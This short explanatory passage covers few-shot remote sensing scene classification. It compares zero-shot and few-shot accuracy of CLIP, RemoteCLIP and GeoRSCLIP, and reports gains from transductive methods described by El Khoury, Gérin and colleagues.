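Zero-shot accuracy also does not always predict a model's accuracy after training on a few labelled images, according to an earlier benchmark on ten collections cited by El Khoury, Gérin and colleagues (2026) in *Locally Consistent Transductive Information Maximization for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification*. RemoteCLIP, for example, scored below CLIP on several collections when it had only the category names. With 32 labelled images per category, it beat CLIP and every other model that Liu and colleagues tested, on all 12 collections.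 Its image vectors had improved, but its matching of images to names had not.

A few labels can matter more than the choice of model. El Khoury and colleagues tested four methods that classify unlabelled images in batches, so that similar images can influence each other's labels. With one labelled image per category, all four beat zero-shot GeoRSCLIP by at least 17.8 points on average. With 16 per category, their own method reached 94.2%. The methods achieved these gains without further training GeoRSCLIP's image and text encoders on overhead images.
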